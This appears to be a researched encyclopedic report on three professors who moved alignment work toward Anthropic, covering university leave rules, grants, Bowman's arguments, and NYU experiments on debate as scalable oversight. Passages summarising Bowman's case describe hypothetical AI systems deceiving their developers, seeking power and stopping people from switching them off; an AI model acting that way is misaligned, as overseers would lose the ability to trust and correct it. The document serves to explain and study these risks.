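# University machine learning labs that turned to alignment and whose leaders joined AI companies

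## What a university lab is, and what it means for its leader to leave

Around 2021 and 2022, a few established machine learning professors turned their university research towards AI alignment, and soon afterwards went to work for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Three of them joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: Samuel Bowman of New York University (NYU), and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. As of October 2026, none of the three appears to have resigned his university post. Bowman has been on leave since 2022, Grosse works for both the university and Anthropic, and Duvenaud returned to Toronto in late 2024.

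Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. When Bowman announced his new alignment group on an NYU website in 2022, he described the task as matching powerful systems to the values and goals of their operators to avoid accidental catastrophes. He thought it was also necessary to get every capable developer to use the techniques and to govern the developers themselves, but he treated these as separate problems.

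A frontier company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models. Its staff can examine those models' internal workings and study them during training. University researchers mostly work with what the companies choose to release, or with smaller models that fit on a university's computers.

### What a principal investigator supplies

The professor who leads a university lab is its principal investigator (PI). The PI applies for grants, picks doctoral students from the department's applicants and supervises them, hires postdocs (researchers with doctorates who hold temporary posts), and decides, more or less firmly, what everyone works on.

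In early 2023, some months into his leave, Bowman advertised for a postdoc in the NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*. He offered at least $90,000 a year for a renewable one-year term, and some freedom to develop a research agenda with the help of junior researchers. NYU provided the rest: membership of the Center for Data Science, which grants doctorates, and of two larger research groups with eighteen and five PIs, a desk in Greenwich Village, and a share of thirty-odd high-end graphics processors "on a good day". Several NYU groups used the same application form, so candidates had to write "Sam Bowman" prominently on theirs. Applicants, funders and other researchers rely on a PI's name to know what sort of research a group within a large department does.

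A lab's funding is also tied to its leader. Duvenaud's CV, last updated in June 2026, lists grants and awards since 2017 totaling about 3.3 million Canadian dollars. The largest are two rounds of a CIFAR AI Chair at $750,000 each (2021 and 2026), a Canada Research Chair at $500,000 (2017) and a Schwartz Reisman Chair at $500,000 (2024). CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, meant its chairs to give individual researchers long-term support and help them train students, according to the University of Toronto's *David Duvenaud named CIFAR AI Chair for research benefiting society* (2021). A department cannot simply give such a chair to a colleague when its holder is away.

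Bowman wrote in his founding post that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". His own, the NYU Alignment Research Group, began as a label for about a dozen people who had agreed to work on certain problems. It still describes itself as a set of researchers and refers questions about funding or publications to its members' individual pages. A lab of this sort is not normally a legal entity. The university employs the postdocs, enrols the students and signs for the grants, usually at the request of a principal investigator.

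A lab does not dissolve on the day its PI leaves. The students remain enrolled in their department, the postdocs keep their contracts until they run out, and the computers stay where they were. The lab loses the PI's attention immediately, and later loses the money and new students that only the PI could bring in. How much it loses, and how fast, depends on the terms of the departure.

### Sabbatical, long leave, dual appointment, resignation

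A sabbatical is a leave of fixed length, usually up to a year, during which the professor keeps the post and most or all of the salary. The University of Toronto calls it research and study leave. Under *Research and Study Leave*, which the university updated in May 2026, a professor with six years of service may apply for six months at full salary or twelve months at 87.5%. The first twelve-month leave after tenure, the award of a permanent post, is paid at 90%. The professor submits a research proposal beforehand and a report afterwards, and department heads are expected to approve most requests. Salary increases, benefits and consideration for promotion continue as usual under the faculty agreement (University of Toronto, 2023).

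Leave on these terms is common. The University of Toronto's *Research & Study Leave Tool* estimates that, on average, one-seventh of the faculty could be on leave in any given year. The leave rules barely cover doctoral students. The closest thing to a protection for students is a clause that lets a department head ask professors to postpone their leaves when too many fall in the same year and teaching programmes would suffer. In practice, a sabbatical rarely forces a student to change supervisor, and the grants stay in place because the professor remains on the faculty. A lab can usually get through a sabbatical year by postponing an admission or two.

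NYU grants sabbaticals on similar conditions of tenure and six years' full-time service, but it bars professors on sabbatical from taking regular paid employment elsewhere, academic or not, with some exceptions for sponsored research. NYU Steinhardt's *Sabbatical Leave Policies and Procedures* restates this rule for one of the university's schools, describes a sabbatical as a privilege, and generally requires at least six years between sabbaticals. At NYU Abu Dhabi (2024), the university's campus in the Gulf, years of service beyond the sixth do not count towards a sabbatical, so professors there cannot save up for a longer one.

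A professor who wants to spend years at a company therefore needs a different kind of leave, normally without pay from the university. NYU's Arts and Science faculty can ask for "Leave Without Pay for Professional Activities", which the university's *To Apply for Sabbatical/Goddard Leave/Personal Leave without Pay/Global Appointment* lists separately from sabbaticals and personal leave. The chair and the divisional dean review leave requests, and sabbatical requests also go to the provost. At Toronto, a year free of all normal teaching generally counts as a leave of absence and earns no credit towards the next research leave.

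A professor's long leave affects his current students much less than it affects admissions, provided he keeps advising them. During a leave he then listed as "2022 through at least 2025", Bowman wrote on his NYU page that he was still advising research at the university but was not accepting new students. In the founding post, he had guessed that the group would take another couple of doctoral students in the next round. An American doctorate commonly takes five or six years, so a professor who admits nobody for that long returns to a lab with no students. His post is not vacant while he is away, so the department may find it hard to appoint a permanent successor. Existing grants can still pay for people, as Bowman's postdoc advertisement suggests, but someone has to apply for new ones.

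A dual appointment, in which a professor holds university and company posts at the same time, keeps more of the lab going than a full departure, but the professor has to divide the week between two jobs. The University of Toronto regulates outside work through its *Policy on Conflict of Interest* (1994), which it still lists among its current policies. A full-time professor needs written approval in advance for any paid outside project that takes more than 20 days in an academic year, and for any combination of outside work likely to exceed 45 days. One day a week at a company would exceed both limits. The department head weighs the effect on teaching, research and service, but under the policy should not unduly restrict such work, since it spreads the faculty's expertise.

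If the outside job would interfere with university duties, the head may still approve it on the condition that the professor takes full or partial unpaid release. A professor who plans to keep the outside job indefinitely may have to give up full-time status. Professors on an appointment of 75% or less need no approval for the outside work itself.

The same policy protects students more directly than the leave rules do. Toronto professors, including part-time ones, must get written permission before making more than trivial use of students in private or paid outside work. They also need it to use students in university-administered research for a company in which they or close family hold a significant financial interest. A PI with a company job can therefore keep admitting and supervising students, but cannot put them to more than trivial use on the company's work without permission. Grants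 can also continue. Grosse, who works at Anthropic, lists a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a Schwartz Reisman Chair and a senior fellowship from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

Resignation is the simplest case. The professor can no longer admit students, and those already enrolled must find another supervisor, change universities or arrange for the old one to advise them from outside. Grants stay with the university, move or end, depending on the funder, and a chair awarded to a named professor at a particular university will probably end. Of the four cases, this is the worst for the lab's students. Its one advantage for the department over a leave that keeps being extended is that the department can hire someone else.

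### The three careers

The three men took different routes, which secondary accounts often confuse. The dates below come from their own pages and from Duvenaud's CV. The final row gives the month when each man's status was last visible.

| | Samuel Bowman | Roger Grosse | David Duvenaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post | Associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science, NYU | Associate professor of computer science, Toronto | Associate professor of computer science and statistical sciences, Toronto; on the faculty since July 2016 |
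| Start at Anthropic | 2022; leave from NYU began that summer | Grosse gives no date | June 2023 |
| Changes of status | Founded the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022 and led it until 2024; leave extended to "at least 2025", then described as long-term | Both posts at once | Left Anthropic in October 2024 and returned to Toronto |
| Latest status | At Anthropic, on long-term leave from NYU (September 2026) | At Toronto and Anthropic (August 2026) | At Toronto (July 2026) |

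Bowman's leave from NYU lengthened in stages. In 2022 he wrote that he had been spending time at Anthropic "on sabbatical", and AISafety.info's short profile, *What is Sam Bowman researching?*, gives the length as the 2022–2023 academic year. On his NYU page he called it research leave, with a question mark for the end date. NYU bars regular employment during a sabbatical, so he was probably using "sabbatical" loosely, though an exception may have covered the early months. He has not said what kind of leave it formally was.

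On his current site, Bowman writes that he is on "long-term leave" and that he is "officially" an associate professor. He gives the same account in his Foresight Institute speaker biography, *Samuel Bowman*, where he mentions the time "when I was active at NYU". Both accounts are his own, so the second does not independently confirm the first. His wording suggests that he has kept the title but stopped doing the job.

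NYU's public record is less clear. As late as September 2026, the university's staff listing, NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman*, still had him on leave "through at least Spring 2025". In July 2026 the university announced that Microsoft had picked the Alignment Research Group for a network of outside teams that test AI systems for weaknesses. NYU Courant's *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft’s External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA)* (2026) names Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, beside the assistant professors He He and Mengye Ren. By his own account, which is more reliable on this point, he stopped leading it in 2024. The announcement does confirm that the group's name was still in use after his daily involvement ended, and that it still attracted some money. Microsoft gave $25,000, less than a third of the minimum salary in the 2023 postdoc advertisement.

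Duvenaud left Toronto temporarily to lead a team of five at Anthropic for about sixteen months, which he calls an extended sabbatical. Toronto's research leave is limited to twelve months, so he must have had some other arrangement for part of that time; the provost can approve leaves that do not fit the rules. The University of Toronto statistics department still listed him as on leave in April 2025, half a year after his job at Anthropic ended. The listing also described him as both an associate and an assistant professor, which suggests that the page was poorly maintained, not that his leave was longer.

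He had worked with other companies before Anthropic. Since November 2016, four months after he started at Toronto, he has held outside roles almost continuously, including at the Canadian AI company Element AI, Google Brain, the investment firm Radical Ventures and the language-model developer Cohere. Most of these roles were advisory, and he kept his chair and his group throughout. The 2023 move was unusual because it took him away from the university.

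Grosse is the hardest of the three to classify. He describes himself as an associate professor and a member of technical staff on Anthropic's alignment science team, and he still lists a campus office and telephone number. He does not say when he started at Anthropic or how he splits his time. The split matters because under Toronto's policy a full-time professor would need approval for a job of that size, and could be asked to go part-time if it had no end date. A professor on an appointment of 75% or less would not need approval.

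## How the NYU and Toronto professors turned to alignment, 2021–2022

Before they turned to alignment, the three professors worked in different parts of machine learning, and only Bowman specialised in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. He had started his doctorate at Stanford as a phonologist and switched to NLP after hearing a guest lecture on neural networks. His co-supervisor, the linguist Chris Potts, later interviewed him about the datasets he had built and his new interest in alignment (*Podcast episode*, 2023).

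### Their earlier research

Bowman and his supervisors built his first well-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), to find out whether neural networks could tell when one sentence follows from another. The best existing collection held about a hundred examples, and a larger one offered only about 5,000 for training, so they paid crowdworkers to write more. Each worker read a description of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one sentence that followed from the description, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. This produced about 500,000 sentence pairs. Neural networks at first only matched older methods on SNLI, but they surpassed them within months.

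At NYU, Bowman repeated the exercise with ten kinds of text, from news articles to telephone transcripts, but provided training examples from only five. The dataset, MultiNLI, was meant to catch systems that had only learned the patterns of one source. To his surprise, systems did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds of text as on the familiar ones.

He then helped create GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. One of them, the Winograd schemas, requires using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The developers of Google's BERT model left it out of their results because they considered it hopeless, but better-trained models of the same kind could do it soon afterwards. Bowman had hoped GLUE would measure gradual progress for a long time.

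Grosse studied how neural networks' parameters change during training and which algorithms adjust them fastest. Duvenaud worked on probabilistic deep learning, which builds neural networks that can represent uncertainty, and was best known for neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs). A common type of deep network updates its internal state h in separate layers, with h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), θ(t)), where θ is the trained parameters. A neural ODE replaces these steps with a continuous rate of change, dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ), and a numerical solver computes the final state. Neither line of work had much to do with alignment or language models.

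### Bowman's argument to NLP researchers

In October 2021, Bowman complained in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that NLP researchers often described current systems as weaker than they were, largely in reaction to hype. Most of his evidence came from how researchers cited old results. In 2017, for example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. Researchers were still citing this result in 2020 as a failing of current systems, although a model from 2019 had scored 69 on the same altered passages.

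He also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the limitations of language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one small-data version of the Winograd test, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model, DeBERTa, reached 96%. Anyone reading the literature as a whole would therefore compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones.

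Bowman also objected to reading much into scores on adversarial test sets, which keep only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. He pointed out that researchers could build such a set against a careful human, since human judges often disagree about the right label.

He thought underclaiming did harm even in the short run. If researchers insist that a system understands nothing, a company that can see it working has little reason to believe them, and may then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. In the longer run, nobody can prepare for much more capable systems while experts deny that current ones have improved.

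Bowman then discussed the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which he said the NLP literature rarely addressed. He set out four hypotheses. Whoever first builds highly capable AI may become powerful enough to escape outside control. A system may be trained towards the wrong objective, or learn the right one badly. A capable system may seek money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal, which is called instrumental convergence. And since people cannot read a neural network's reasoning directly, they may not notice any of this in time. None of the arguments was conclusive, he wrote, but all had withstood straightforward attempts to refute them.

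He asked his colleagues only to find out whether the hypotheses were true. If they were, he argued, NLP should put less effort into building larger models and more into interpretability, control and evaluation. He also wanted researchers to say so if they were false, because the hypotheses were already attracting a good deal of money and political attention. He wrote that one foundation had spent over $200 million on the problem, citing in a footnote the grants list of Open Philanthropy, which would soon help fund his own group.

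Accurate measurement of current systems is useful whether or not the risk from future systems is real, but a lab devoted to aligning future systems makes sense only if it is. Bowman explained why he thought the risk was real in the Alignment Research Group's founding post, published on the NYU website in 2022.

Bowman started with how fast and haphazard recent progress had been. Systems had matched human scores on most of the benchmarks that researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019. Several of their most useful abilities had appeared by accident. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at learning a task from a few examples and at reasoning in written steps, though its developers had designed it for neither. Companies had a commercial reason to keep building larger models, even without knowing what they could do. He thought that another decade or so at this rate could plausibly bring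 human-like performance on most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning.

People would then set such systems to work on long tasks. A model could do this without having been trained to have goals of its own, as long as it could write a plan, carry it out and revise it when something went wrong. But most simple goals become dangerous when a system pursues them hard enough. A system that really maximised a product's profits would have reason to coerce customers, overpower regulators and stop anybody from switching it off.

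The usual remedy, training a model on human feedback, might fail without anyone noticing. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, a model with little understanding of its situation may learn to tell the truth, but one that knows who its developers are and what they think may learn to say whatever they believe. It would earn the same rewards until the developers were wrong about something. Bowman concluded that the danger strictly required only that systems become competent enough and remain too opaque for people to check their reasoning. He expected the first to follow from current trends and the second from continued use of deep learning.

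The case was weakest on deception and power-seeking. Bowman acknowledged that models in 2022 did not show the awareness of their own situation that such behaviour would need. He found this only partly reassuring, because it also meant that researchers could not study the problem in their usual way, by running a model and recording its mistakes. His group would have to build artificial versions of the problem with existing models, for instance by having people solve tasks with the help of an unreliable model that knew more than they did.

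He rejected a worldwide halt to AI research, which he thought would require unprecedented surveillance and lose much of the technology's benefit. That left two tasks, making powerful systems safe and governing the people who run them. He chose to work on alignment himself because many of its open problems "look like NLP research," which he was trained to do.

His reasoning also gave him grounds for leaving the university. He complained that academics judged language models by older systems, or by ones small enough to run on university computers. He suggested that readers who wanted a job in alignment look at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the non-profit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's university group at Berkeley. He conceded that some of these organisations were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the field, but thought that if they were hiring people to work on safety,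 it was worth helping them succeed.

### The objections he met

Some people who read a draft of the 2021 paper doubted Bowman's explanation of underclaiming. They pointed out that researchers in every field disparage earlier work, often to make their own new method look better, and that resistance to hype may have little to do with it. Bowman agreed that he had been too charitable about some authors' motives. His examples of underclaiming were still valid, but they were no longer evidence of a field bent on correcting industry's exaggerations.

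Potts worried about the effect outside universities. People had emailed him wanting, roughly, to screen job applicants with a model he had helped train on film reviews, and he was tempted to tell them flatly that it could not be done. Bowman replied that he had been writing for researchers about how they talk to one another. He said researchers could show rigorously that the film-review model was a bad way to screen applicants without claiming that language models in general were useless.

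Bowman and Potts had also disagreed on Twitter, in the autumn of 2022, about whether language models could handle negation. Bowman had written in the founding post that ten minutes with one of OpenAI's models was enough to refute anyone who said they could not. Models did badly when Potts asked them to reason about negation as a semanticist would, but did well when Bowman gave them little stories to continue. Potts concluded that both were right, and said he would still not trust such a model to read a legal contract. Bowman's claim was therefore true of ordinary text but too strong as a general statement, and he had accused others of making overly general claims about what models could not do.

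Potts first raised the meaning of the word "alignment". Bowman explained it by dividing the training of a model into two parts. Developers first teach the model about language and the world, which gives it capabilities, and then get it to do the particular thing they want, which is alignment. Potts said that on this definition, alignment was just the everyday work of improving a system. Bowman accepted that the word adds little when one is adapting BERT to a new task, but he thought it became useful when people asked about future systems that might be fully able to do what we want and still not do it.

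Potts then asked whom a system is supposed to be aligned with. A developer could align it with the needs of people alive today or of future people, with the rich or the poor, and every choice would leave some people worse off. He suspected that advocates of alignment were using a technical term to slip in their own answers to these questions. Bowman replied that researchers commonly split the problem into technical alignment, which tries to make a system reliably follow instructions, whoever gives them, and AI governance, which considers who should give them and what to do when a few companies own the most powerful systems. He thought technical researchers could make progress on their half separately, though he was not sure he completely agreed with the split, since some promising methods aim to teach models particular values.

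This answers Potts only if someone is also working to prevent misuse, because a technique that makes a model obey any operator will work for a bad one. Bowman had warned in the founding post that human-level AI could give a government the equivalent of one censor or intelligence agent for every citizen. He told Potts that he wanted to take part in policy discussions and hire people who understood ethics and policy, but that a professor trained in linguistics and NLP was not in a great position to lead those discussions.

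Alignment researchers also drew suspicion because many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and whose members often discuss the distant future. In the founding post, Bowman said that the movement had influenced him "a little, but not really". He had been in touch with its members since Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI. He maintained that the argument deserved consideration regardless of its supporters' history.

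### What other language researchers thought

Bowman and ten co-authors also surveyed how widely their colleagues shared these worries. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) collected answers in May and June 2022, about half a year after the underclaiming paper. It received 480 completed forms and reported results for the 327 people who had written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition.

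Among those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 73% thought that automation could plausibly change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. 58% thought NLP researchers should treat the development and risks of artificial general intelligence as a significant priority.

The sample was not random. Americans made up 58% of it, against 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. People already interested in arguments about AI may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers' own networks probably brought in others. The question was also hard to interpret. Some respondents said they would have agreed if it had described something milder than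 nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues thought the 36% figure understated serious concern about AI. Others objected to describing AI as making "decisions", because people choose the data, the design and how the systems are used. Respondents could also call a catastrophe plausible without expecting one or thinking that alignment research would prevent it. Still, the result shows that Bowman's concern was a minority view in NLP in 2022, though not an eccentric one.

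The survey also covered the role of companies, one of which he was about to join. Most respondents expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade (82%) and thought private firms already had too much influence over the field (74%). Academics were much more likely than people in industry to think firms had too much influence (82% against 58%).

### Grosse and Duvenaud

The Toronto professors gave shorter accounts of their reasons. Grosse explained his in *Roger Grosse*, an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Humanity had made dangerous technologies before, he wrote, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with ours. He thought that people would probably build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades, and that a good outcome depended on preparing well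 in advance.

Grosse wanted to move his group as far towards safety as he could without lowering the standard of its work, and chose problems that suited its training in deep learning. One was to get neural networks to give answers that are easy to check, using prover-verifier games. In these games, one network tries to convince another, which learns when to accept, and the researchers design the game so that the best strategy for both is to use a valid proof system. He also wanted to know when training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own, which may differ from the training objective. The other problems were closer to his earlier work. He wanted to develop better tools for understanding networks and to predict more accurately how performance improves with scale.

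Bowman wrote a statement for the same Future of Life Institute series, also undated, while he was still an assistant professor. He stressed accidents, arguing that companies would keep putting AI into higher-stakes uses whether or not anyone had shown it to be reliable. Since future systems might share their basic parts with current ones, he thought it was worth finding the dangerous failures early. This argument justifies university research better than his later warnings about deception do, because it implies that academics can learn something useful from models they can run.

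Duvenaud dated the change at Toronto to before 2021. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed him in the week he finished at Anthropic in 2024. Duvenaud recalled that "around 2017" he and Grosse had decided to try at last to contribute to AI safety, and that each had taken on doctoral students. The rest of the change was gradual. For years he was a mainstream academic with an interest in the subject, and safety researchers hoped to recruit him partly for the respectability he would bring. Duvenaud was recalling events from seven years earlier, but his account fits the statement by Grosse, who described his own research up to then as mostly about understanding and improving neural networks and presented the safety work as partly still planned. The two probably took up safety as a side interest well before they reorganised their research around it.

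In the same interview Duvenaud said little about what had first persuaded him, but he explained that tenure and an established reputation now left him free to work on problems that other researchers had little incentive to touch. By 2024 he thought that many sensible people were working on alignment at Anthropic and far fewer were asking what would become of humanity if they succeeded. He feared that people whose labour nobody needs would slowly lose ground even with loyal AI systems to represent them, much as animals do despite having human activists. Systems that spent resources on humans would be competing with others that spent everything on growth.

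### Open Philanthropy's money and the start of the NYU group

In 2022 Open Philanthropy, which advises the foundation Good Ventures on its grants, funded alignment projects at many universities in a single round. Researchers had to apply with projects that worked with deep learning systems. In a March 2024 update, Open Philanthropy put the total at $15,700,072 and named 23 recipients. Grosse's grant was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Bowman's was for better ways of using human feedback. Bowman's NYU colleague He He received one for work on truthful and honest AI. Duvenaud was not among the recipients named.

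Good Ventures dates the award to April 2022. In May 2025 it revised the total to $16,604,737, and its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* includes one more recipient, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Neither organisation gives individual amounts. An even split of the earlier total would give each of the 23 recipients about $680,000, but the grants may have differed widely, and the list may be incomplete. A grant of that size would have paid a few researchers for a few years. In the founding post, Bowman estimated that the couple of hundred people then working on AI safety had about 0.1% of the funding that went into advancing AI, and he encouraged others in his field to apply to the same funder.

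Bowman began hiring at NYU in May 2022, a month after the award. He wanted to set up a research centre modelled on Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, starting with a project on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Open Philanthropy was paying for the project, probably out of the April grant, though Bowman did not say so. For some junior positions, he would accept a few thoughtful forum posts in place of a research record, and he was willing to match industry salaries for the right candidate. He warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the coming year because he would be visiting Anthropic, so the first recruits needed to be fairly independent.

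The founding post dates from the second half of 2022, after his leave had begun, since it mentions the sabbatical and looks ahead to the next round of doctoral applications. The NYU group therefore started work with its founder already at a company, and the recruits from the May advertisement knew about this arrangement before they applied.

Bowman described the dozen or so founding members as research scientists and doctoral students, along with an outside adviser and a second PI who would collaborate with him. Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student at the time, was trying to show that language models trained to be honest on some questions can fail to be honest on others, according to his NYU Center for Data Science profile. He worked in the group under both Bowman and He He, but the centre lists only He He as his faculty adviser. He He's interests were close enough for this to work. In a statement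 for the Future of Life Institute, she said that she wanted AI systems to avoid catastrophic failure in situations unlike those they were trained on.

Bowman does not seem to have planned a long absence. In February 2023 he told Potts that he was grateful to be on sabbatical "this particular year", when it was unusually hard to know what to advise new doctoral students. He also said he meant to spend more time on policy as the sabbatical ended.

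## The NYU group's research on overseeing language models, 2022–2024

Bowman was on leave for most of the period in which his NYU group did its best-known work. Much of that work was about how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do and may be mistaken or dishonest, a problem from his founding post. Researchers call methods for this scalable oversight. They often test a method by sandwiching, in which non-experts try to match experts' answers with help from a knowledgeable but unreliable adviser. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can count the non-experts' mistakes.

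### Two experiments in which debate did not help

One method of overseeing AI systems is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue before a human judge who knows less than they do. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a system trained to win these debates should learn to tell the truth.

The NYU researchers first tested debate with human writers in place of AI systems. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They paid 14 freelancers to read the stories and write short arguments, each defending one answer with up to three extracts. Half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. Writers earned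 50 cents each time they persuaded a judge of a wrong answer and 10 cents for a right one, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. At different times they saw the story alone, the story with extracts, or the story with both extracts and arguments. The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, 72.3% to 74.0% with extracts, and 67.7% to 71.7% with extracts and arguments. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after feeling misled.

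Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they never answered each other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding rebuttals. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per decision and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals. When abstaining paid more, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A study with so few judges might have missed a small benefit, but accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with the arguments.

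### What changed in 2023

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used stories from QuALITY but reached the opposite conclusion. Julian Michael, who had led the survey of NLP researchers, shared first authorship with Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein.

The group's most important change was to hide the story from the judges. Judges in the earlier experiments could skim the text, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. The new judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine.

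Judges could also question the debaters, and they decided when to stop. A debater never knew which round would be the last, so an opponent might still have time to expose any lie. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge then gave a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm rewards honesty, because judges can expect the best score by reporting exactly what they believe. The other term makes extra rounds slightly costly. A judge who gave up immediately, with 50% on each answer, would score −1.

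The debaters were also stronger. Of the 19 people who took turns debating and judging, 12 were undergraduates from NYU's competitive debating team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student.

The 2022 and 2023 experiments compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish's comparison group saw the evidence without the arguments, so the 2022 experiments tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave their comparison group a "consultant", a single adviser who defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. This was a deliberately harsh version of training on human feedback, where a model can earn approval by sounding right. The 2023 experiment therefore tested whether two opposed advocates are better than one who may be lying. It had no condition in which judges saw quotations without arguments, so it does not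 overturn the earlier results, and both findings could be correct.

### One debate, from hidden story to verdict

Michael and colleagues picked several interesting transcripts to publish, so these are not typical sessions. In one, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a character in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The story is about a Russian and an American spy who have surgery to look like each other. Answer A, which was correct, was that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began knowing only the question and the two answers, and gave each answer a 50% chance.

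The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. Debater A quoted a report that two Cuban agents were under arrest and someone had found a cache of small arms. The Cubans claimed that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, objecting that A's evidence did not mention arms, and asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

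A replied that the quotation did mention arms, and quoted Pashkov calling himself "short and fat" when asked his hospital gown size. B quoted more of the sale and argued that Russia and Cuba were allies against the United States. The judge admitted the mistake about the arms, moved to 60% for A, and asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

In the third round, A quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and a later line in which an official reports that the car and the invoice have been found. The judge had twice asked B for a longer extract from the sale. B now supplied one, but it showed the invoice going into Pashkov's pocket, which supported A. The judge observed that B had not contested any of A's evidence, put a 99% probability on A and stopped. After two extra rounds, the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.1, or about −0.11.

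Another judge got the same question with only a consultant, who defended B for eleven turns. When the judge pressed for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but played it down, and never mentioned the invoice in the car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still chose B with 60% confidence. In the debate, the opponent had a strong incentive to quote the line about the car.

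### How strong the result was

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. The best achievable figure was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were wrong or arguable. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed 3.5% of the story. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Only the debates between people gave judges a better average score than they would have got by giving up at the start.

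The difference between 84% and 74% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). Michael and colleagues also started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy comparison until June, so the participants in the two conditions only partly overlapped and differed in experience. The result is reasonable evidence that debate can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

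Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time. Other mistakes looked easier to fix. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round.

The researchers cared more about whether debate would keep working as AI systems became better at arguing. They ran another 163 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debater or consultant and people as judges. The judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, so Michael and colleagues concluded that debate should become more useful as systems improve.

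This conclusion depends on GPT-4 being simply a weaker version of a human debater, which is doubtful. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at arguing for false answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). In debates, 35% of what GPT-4 quoted was material it had already used, compared with 3% for people.

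Michael and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the results of such training, with a language model as judge. On questions it classed as hard, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after hearing a single consultant. On easy questions the figures were 82.5% and 73.5%. But the judge did almost as well as after a debate when two consultants argued separately for opposite answers, scoring 62.0% on hard questions and 82.2% on easy ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, even if they never reply to each other. The judge was also equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, which casts some doubt on the idea that the 2022 experiments failed because they were too short. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*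 (2026) makes a similar positive claim for judges weaker than the models they assess, and cites both the 2022 negative result and GPQA, the group's next major test.

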